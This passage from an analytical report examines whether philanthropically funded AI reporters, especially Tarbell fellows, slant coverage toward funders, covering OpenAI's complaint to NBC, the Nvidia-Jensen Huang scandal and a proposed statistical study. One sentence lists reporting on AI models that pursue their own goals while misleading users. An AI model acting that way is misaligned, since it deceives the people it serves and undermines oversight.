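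Researchers who observe a newsroom see more, but not everything. At IRIN, they couldn't see private messages or attend some sensitive meetings, and nobody from Jynwel agreed to an interview. Staff also knew academics were reading their discussions, which may have made them more careful about what they wrote.

Counting articles doesn't depend on what people will admit, but it requires a large sample. At IRIN's December rate, two months would yield only 76 items. If 20% of those items were critical of some target before a change of donor, the share would have to change by about 13 percentage points for researchers to be likely to detect it, however many later items they included. To detect a fall from 20% to 15% four times out of five, at the usual level of statistical significance, they would need about 900 articles with the funding and 900 without.

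AI coverage could supply enough articles to compare grant-funded fellows with colleagues on the same desks. A fellow who publishes three articles a week for nine months writes about 117, so eight fellows would produce more than 900. Tarbell had 24 fellows at work in November 2026. Articles by the same reporter tend to resemble each other, so the study would need more of them than if each were independent. The people scoring the articles would have to do so without seeing the bylines.

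## Does published AI coverage reflect its funders' views?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of grant-funded AI reporters and their unfunded colleagues. The dispute over what funded reporters write has focused on a few cases: a 2025 NBC News article about OpenAI, complaints from conservative outlets about Tarbell's fellows, and the coverage of Jensen Huang, who resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November 2026 and returned eleven days later.

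### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

OpenAI complained to NBC that Tarbell had paid the reporter who wrote about OpenAI's legal threats, but did not complain that the article was wrong. NBC added a note about Tarbell's funding from FLI, one of the groups in the article. OpenAI declined to comment when Tani asked about the dispute.

Crosson, who runs Tarbell, called it "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. An executive at an outlet that had worked with Tarbell told Tani that OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

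OpenAI was making a similar accusation about the nonprofits themselves. It had subpoenaed several critics, apparently believing that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were behind them, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*, which drew on a San Francisco Standard report. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes the founder of Encode, an advocacy group caught up in the dispute, calling any suggestion of a hidden motive "false and a distraction".

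No one has alleged that Tarbell paid for any of this other coverage. Gizmodo's headline is harsher than anything the critics have quoted from NBC. Reporters without a fellowship evidently thought the dispute was newsworthy too.

NBC was still right to disclose the connection, because a reporter in that position might go easy on FLI, for example by not asking who funds it. OpenAI isn't known to have accused the NBC fellow of going easy on FLI, though that would have been the obvious complaint if the article had given grounds for it.

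### Complaints about the fellows' output

In November 2025 the Washington Examiner reviewed what Tarbell's fellows had published that year and found AI safety and regulation among the most common subjects. Its examples were mostly alarming, and covered chatbots that might enable self-harm or eating disorders, leaks of sensitive data, deepfakes, cheating, bigoted models, data centres' energy use, and models that pursue their own goals while misleading users.

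Only the last of these is a distinctive concern of people who fear an AI catastrophe. The others are common in technology reporting, and Tarbell's donors aren't known for taking up electricity use as a cause. The Examiner also gave no count of articles, so readers can't tell what share of the fellows' output was about safety, or how that share compares with the rest of the desk's.

The Examiner conceded that a few of the stories were about good uses of AI, but added that the same fellows often wrote negative ones too. It cited the fellow at the South China Morning Post, who reported that AI had made a Chinese technology firm's research more efficient and, a few days later, covered a study suggesting that flattery from chatbots could harm mental health. Editors would want roughly this mix of favourable and unfavourable stories from a reporter on any beat.

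The Examiner also pointed out that negative headlines attract more readers. This could also explain the whole pattern, because it applies to every reporter, whoever pays them. Crosson replied that Tarbell supports journalism "from a wide range of perspectives".

Fox News returned to the subject in August 2026 with *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* (Briceno, 2026). The article named Time and The Verge among outlets that weren't telling readers about the fellowship, and stressed that one of Tarbell's backers had invested in Anthropic. Its complaint was mainly about disclosure. According to Amuse on X, Crosson told Fox that host outlets must disclose the fellowship on authors' pages. Tarbell usually asks newsrooms to disclose it and leaves the decision to them, so either it had tightened its rule or one of the accounts is imprecise.

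Disclosure seems to have improved by November, at least in the articles that critics attacked. The Verge identified Robert Hart as a senior Tarbell fellow on the page of his article about Huang. Greta Reich disclosed her fellowship in USA Today, and The Dispatch mentioned Tarbell in Jack Kubinec's biography.

Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a partisan post named after Tarbell's average payment per article, more bluntly accuses the funded articles of portraying AI as "a slow-motion apocalypse", but names none that does. It also calls Moskovitz a major shareholder in a company that wants regulation to keep out its rivals. The post concedes that no public memo shows Tarbell giving orders to reporters, and argues instead that Tarbell decides which pitches get paid.

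### Do the counterexamples hold up?

Tani wrote that some of the fellows' work had been positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but he named no articles. The South China Morning Post story supports the claim about positive coverage, and it is a good example because a hostile reviewer found it.

The clearest example of criticism of Anthropic comes from Tarbell's own newsletter, Transformer. In *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, Hashim asked why Anthropic's chief executive proposes such timid policies if he believes that extreme danger is close. Hashim wrote that this mismatch makes it easy to dismiss Amodei as a boss "crying wolf to shape regulation in his favor". Tarbell's critics accuse Anthropic of much the same thing.

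An outlet trying to protect its donors' shares would be very unlikely to publish that article. But Hashim objected that Amodei asks for too little, and people as worried about AI as Tallinn and Coefficient Giving's staff could easily agree. The article is good evidence that Transformer doesn't simply adopt Anthropic's positions, but it does little to show that Transformer's views differ much from its funders'.

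The range of views is wider on liability, where two outlets that had grants from the philanthropy now called Coefficient Giving published nearly opposite arguments. Transformer ran an article by Jess Miers and Ray Yeh arguing that users might end up worse off if courts held AI companies liable for how their chatbots handle mental health. The Argument ran an article headlined "We need to be able to sue AI companies".

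Machine Gods, the podcast that Tarbell helped launch, spent part of an episode on Anthropic's history in the week the company went public. In the extract broadcast as NPR's *Machine Gods* (2026), Newton first disclosed that his fiancé works at the company. Roose then read from notes he made on a 2023 visit. He had found "nothing fake or cynical" in the staff's fear of AI, and called Anthropic the most worried company he had covered. Newton said the panic no longer seemed so silly.

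That account flatters Anthropic, presenting its people as sincere and proved right by events. But Roose also made fun of them, saying he had never met a group so badly in need of an anti-anxiety drug, and admitted that he couldn't see why anybody would invest. He formed these opinions at The New York Times three years before Tarbell paid for the podcast, so the grant can't have created them, though it may have given them a new outlet.

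### What happened to Jensen Huang

In October 2026, The New York Times reported that intelligence agencies had told President Trump that Huang was believed to be in a relationship with a Chinese spy. The woman, Alice Huang (no relation), used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers and denies that its chips reached China. Beijing has called the spying claim a smear.

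IndustryWeek's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* gives the order of events. Huang admitted to an affair on Sunday 8 November, and Nvidia's board announced an inquiry the same day but said it still had confidence in him. On Wednesday the Times reported a second affair, with an Nvidia vice president. Huang resigned on Thursday, by which time the company had lost $800 billion in value since the weekend. *Jensen Huang Is Becoming a Problem for Trump's Hands-Off AI Agenda* (Wright, 2026) recounts that Trump then spoke to the board himself, and that Nvidia announced Huang's return on 23 November.

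The critics' case against the press rests on who wrote which articles during these events. On Monday 9 November, Hashim published "Jensen Huang should resign" in Transformer. On Tuesday, four current Tarbell fellows had articles in The Verge, USA Today, The Dispatch and the South China Morning Post. Articles credited to fellows at the Los Angeles Times, CNBC and NPR came after the resignation. Amuse on X counted seven current fellows with bylines or credits in four days. Freedom Bunker added that five of the first 11 episodes of Machine Gods dealt with Huang, and repeated a social media post that called the articles a "coordinated wave".

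Tarbell's donors do have something to gain on this theory. Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, and Huang was a prominent critic of the AI-risk arguments on which Anthropic built its brand. *Jensen Huang has a bone to pick with Dario Amodei* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Huang said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and accused him of thinking AI is "so scary that only they should do it". Anthropic has also lobbied for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which Nvidia opposes.

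The motive is weaker than it looks, though. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, and its shareholders would probably not have wanted the leading AI chip company to slump in November, the week before the sale.

### Who broke the story, and when

The New York Times broke the story, and even Amuse on X notes that none of the six people with bylines was a Tarbell fellow. The Times had first reported on Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed in October 2025, according to *The Nvidia Coup, the Great AI Battle*, a left-wing Common Dreams article that doubts the spy story. Sanger, Mickle and colleagues were still leading the paper's coverage in December with *How the Nvidia spy scandal revealed the AI arms race*.

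Tarbell announced its grants to Machine Gods and NPR on 5 October, more than three weeks before the scoop, so it can't have been paying for coverage of a scandal that nobody had yet reported. It might have expected the podcast to be hard on AI companies in general, but that would be a reason to choose these hosts, not evidence of a campaign against one man.

The timing of the fellows' articles also has a simple explanation. Huang admitted the affair on a Sunday, so most reporters on the beat would have written about it on Monday or Tuesday. Similar analysis appeared elsewhere. Talking Points Memo's *NVIDIA's Perfect Storm Swirl Around Trump and the AI Industry*, published the day after the admission, already asked why an administration so hostile to China had let it buy more of Nvidia's chips.

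### Seven fellows in four days

Whether seven is a high count depends heavily on what share of reporters without a fellowship covered the same story. If 30% of all AI reporters covered it in those four days, 24 fellows would be expected to produce about seven bylines by chance (24 × 0.3 = 7.2). Nobody has measured the actual percentage.

| Share of AI reporters who covered the story | Fellows expected to cover it | Chance that seven or more would |
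|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | Under 1% |
| 20% | 4.8 | 19% |
| 30% | 7.2 | 61% |
| 50% | 12 | 99% |

Seven fellows would be surprisingly many if the share were 10% and surprisingly few if it were 50%, in which case critics could as easily accuse Tarbell of holding its fellows back. The true share was probably not low, because the story was the sudden fall of the best-known executive in the industry. But a general newspaper assigns only one or two people to a story like this, and some fellows work at outlets such as Scientific American, where it is a less natural subject.

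The table also oversimplifies by treating each reporter's decision as independent. Reporters follow each other's coverage, so large clusters are more likely than the last column implies, whether or not the reporters share a funder.

Critics don't agree on which fellows to count. Freedom Bunker relays a tally by Kevin Bass, who wrote the viral post about Tarbell in September, of 16 articles on the affair by fellows at seven outlets. His seven include Newcomer and Scientific American but not The Verge or USA Today, which are on Amuse's list. The lists may differ only because they cover different dates. Somebody with access to a news database could replace both in a day or two by comparing the 24 fellows with 48 colleagues, two from each fellow's desk. If 14 of the colleagues had also written about Huang in those four days, their rate would be 29%, the same as the fellows'. If only 4 had, their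 rate would be 8%, and the fellows' higher rate would need explaining.

### The same expert twice

Amuse on X points out that Reich and Kubinec both quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that lists Tarbell's two largest donors, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among its supporters. Reich's disclosure covered her own salary but not her source's employer, so readers had no easy way of knowing that the same donors supported both.

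That is a fair criticism of the disclosure, but as evidence of influence it has the same weakness as the count of bylines, because a well-known specialist on chips and China will be quoted in many articles. If one in five articles about the affair quoted Fedasiuk, the chance that at least two of seven fellows would do so is 42%. Freedom Bunker acknowledges that the analyst whom Bass found most often in the coverage works at the Council on Foreign Relations, which neither critic names as one of the donors' grantees.

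The podcast is a stronger example. The guest on the 18 November episode of Machine Gods was Ben Buchanan, whom the hosts introduced as the architect of the original chip export controls. Buchanan advises Anthropic, as Newton said on air while again mentioning his own fiancé. He also used to run a project at a Georgetown University centre that Open Philanthropy launched with $55 million. The episode opened with an advertisement for 80,000 Hours and closed with thanks to Tarbell, and Coefficient is the largest funder of both.

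Buchanan was an obvious person to ask about export controls, and the show disclosed his tie to Anthropic. But he opposed Nvidia in the argument over chips. A listener would have had to look up several grants to see how much of the hour was connected to one philanthropy.

### Five episodes of eleven

Machine Gods launched on 21 October, and all five of its Huang episodes came out between 4 and 18 November. Its first month happened to coincide with an unusually big story, but the show also covered other subjects. In an extract that NPR (2026) broadcast on 6 November, Roose and Newton discussed what local votes against data centres would mean for AI companies, and most of their jokes were about OpenAI and Elon Musk.

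They did make strong claims about Huang. Roose suggested on 11 November that this might be the most significant intelligence operation since the Cold War. According to Amuse, The Wall Street Journal reported on 24 November that officials had no conclusive intelligence that Beijing had tasked Alice Huang with gathering information on Huang, or that she had passed on any secrets. Roose's suggestion now looks exaggerated, although he hedged it and noted that Huang was lobbying for minimal export controls long before the relationship.

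Writers with no known link to Tarbell made claims at least as sweeping. The Hindustan Times opinion column *Jensen Huang Is a White House Scandal* called the affair a successful Chinese espionage operation and potentially as big as Watergate. The Ringer, best known for sport and popular culture, published *The Biggest Lie in the Jensen Huang Story* (2026), which accused Nvidia of helping China stay in the AI race.

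### Transformer's editorial

Hashim's call for Huang to resign comes closest, of the examples critics cite, to a funded outlet taking its funders' side. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, and one of Coefficient's grantmakers has counted chip export controls among the main achievements of people working on AI risk. Freedom Bunker points out that the editorial carried no funding disclosure. Transformer promises disclosure only when it reports on its funders, and Nvidia isn't one.

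Hashim's stated reason was that Huang had misled employees, investors and the public by describing his dealings with Alice Huang as normal. That had nothing to do with export controls, but Hashim had long criticized Nvidia's position. In *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda*, he warned that Beijing was pretending not to need Nvidia's chips so that Washington would allow sales of better ones, and that David Sacks seemed to be falling for it. He had also published *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* before the scandal.

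Hashim therefore held his view of Nvidia well before November. Coefficient pays for a newsletter whose editor already agrees with it about chips. This selection effect is sizeable here because the editor chooses the newsletter's subjects as well as its opinions.

### What everyone else was saying

Politicians with no stake in AI safety also took up the case against Huang, and they would have been slower to do so if the fellows had invented it. The Senate Banking Committee questioned him harshly for three hours on 3 December. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said afterwards that senators did not believe Huang had been forthcoming with all the facts, according to RealClearPolitics' *What the Nvidia Hearing Left Unanswered*. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, accused him of lying to Congress. In 12 hours with House investigators, Huang had already admitted under oath that Alice Huang had unmonitored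 access to his devices in China, the Hindustan Times reported.

Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, was among his defenders and asked whether Congress might give China the lead by "killing NVIDIA". The senators spoke weeks after the fellows' articles appeared, so press coverage could have influenced them, but they also drew on their own testimony and the administration's intelligence.

Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, published one of the fullest rebuttals of the idea that journalists manufactured the affair. He argued that even the most generous version of events would justify sacking almost any chief executive. Mowshowitz is not a neutral judge, since he has advised Tallinn's fund on its grants and, in thezvi's *AI #196*, gave thanks for being trusted to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in. But readers can easily check his argument against Huang's own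 admissions, and it doesn't depend on who funds him.

Other outlets disagreed about what the scandal meant. Croucher (2026), in the Newsweek analysis *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, argued from the same facts that America should accelerate. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *The Jensen Huang Scandal* (2026), thought the real winners were China hawks and other giant AI firms. Common Dreams dismissed the spy story as part of a project to manufacture fear of China.

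None of the seven fellows' articles, as their critics describe them, takes any of these views. Hart wrote that Huang's conduct had endangered America's position in the AI race, and Reich wrote about the risks to national security. Others were plain explainers, such as the South China Morning Post's account of who Alice Huang was. The range may be narrower only because the fellows were writing news while the dissent came from commentators. It could also result from Tarbell tending to pick people who take AI, and the race with China, very seriously.

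### A test of the content

A sound study would compare every AI article a group of fellows wrote during their placements with every AI article by the staff reporters who worked beside them. It would also include what both groups wrote beforehand, so that researchers could separate a selection effect from a direct effect.

Suppose coders judge that 50% of the fellows' earlier articles were critical of AI companies, against 40% of their future colleagues', and that the figures during the placements are 60% and 50%. The gap is 10 points both times, which would mean that Tarbell picked more critical reporters but did not make them more critical. If the fellows had reached 65% instead, the extra 5 points would be the direct effect of the fellowship, including its three-month course. The blogger Stephen Downes, commenting on Tani's story, thought Tarbell had already exercised its influence by choosing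 the fellows. The earlier 10-point gap would measure that influence.

Many fellows are early in their careers and have published few earlier articles, or wrote about other subjects. Senior fellows would be more useful, because the Tarbell Center requires them to have at least seven years' experience. Former fellows who stay in journalism could provide a third period for comparison, after the funding ends. Amuse on X names two former fellows who covered Huang this autumn, Aisha Down at The Guardian and Jared Perlo at NBC.

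Two people would score each article separately, with the byline, the outlet's name and any note about Tarbell removed. Raw agreement can mislead because some of it happens by chance. If both call half the articles critical, they would agree on about 50% by chance, so 80% agreement is only 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If agreement were much lower than that, the scores would reflect the coders' moods more than the articles.

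A language model could read thousands of articles much faster than people can. But the strongest models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a model from any of these companies would be scoring coverage about its own maker. Researchers would at least need to compare the scores of several models with each other and with those of human coders.

Tone alone wouldn't show whether coverage reflects its funders' views, because donors who wanted the public to fear AI would hope for different articles than donors who wanted to protect their stake in Anthropic.

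| What coders would record | If the grants spread fear of AI | If the grants protect Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Tone towards OpenAI and Google | Harsher than colleagues' | Harsher than colleagues' |
| Tone towards Anthropic | Harsher than colleagues' | Gentler than colleagues' |
| Bad news about Anthropic | Fellows cover it as often as colleagues do, or more | Fellows cover it less often |
| Experts quoted | More who warn of catastrophe | More who support rules that Anthropic favours |

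The row on bad news matters because scoring published articles can't detect stories that a reporter didn't cover. Researchers could list, say, 20 unfavourable stories about Anthropic that several outlets ran in a year, and check which reporters on each desk covered them. They could also look up the employer of every expert quoted in the funded coverage and count how many of those employers appear in the published grants of Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The same count for colleagues' articles would again show the normal rate.

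Editors would complicate the results, because a fellow who is mostly assigned stories about lawsuits will write critical articles whatever the fellow thinks. Comparing fellows with colleagues on the same desk would partly address this, since they share an editor, but not if the editor gives the fellow a narrower brief. Fellows might also influence their colleagues' articles by sharing sources or ideas, which would shrink the difference between their coverage and make the fellowship look less influential than it was.

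Researchers could do the study without Tarbell's cooperation, because Tarbell's website lists its fellows and many of the stories it has supported, and the articles are public. The study's funder would need to have no stake in the answer, which rules out Coefficient Giving and the AI companies.
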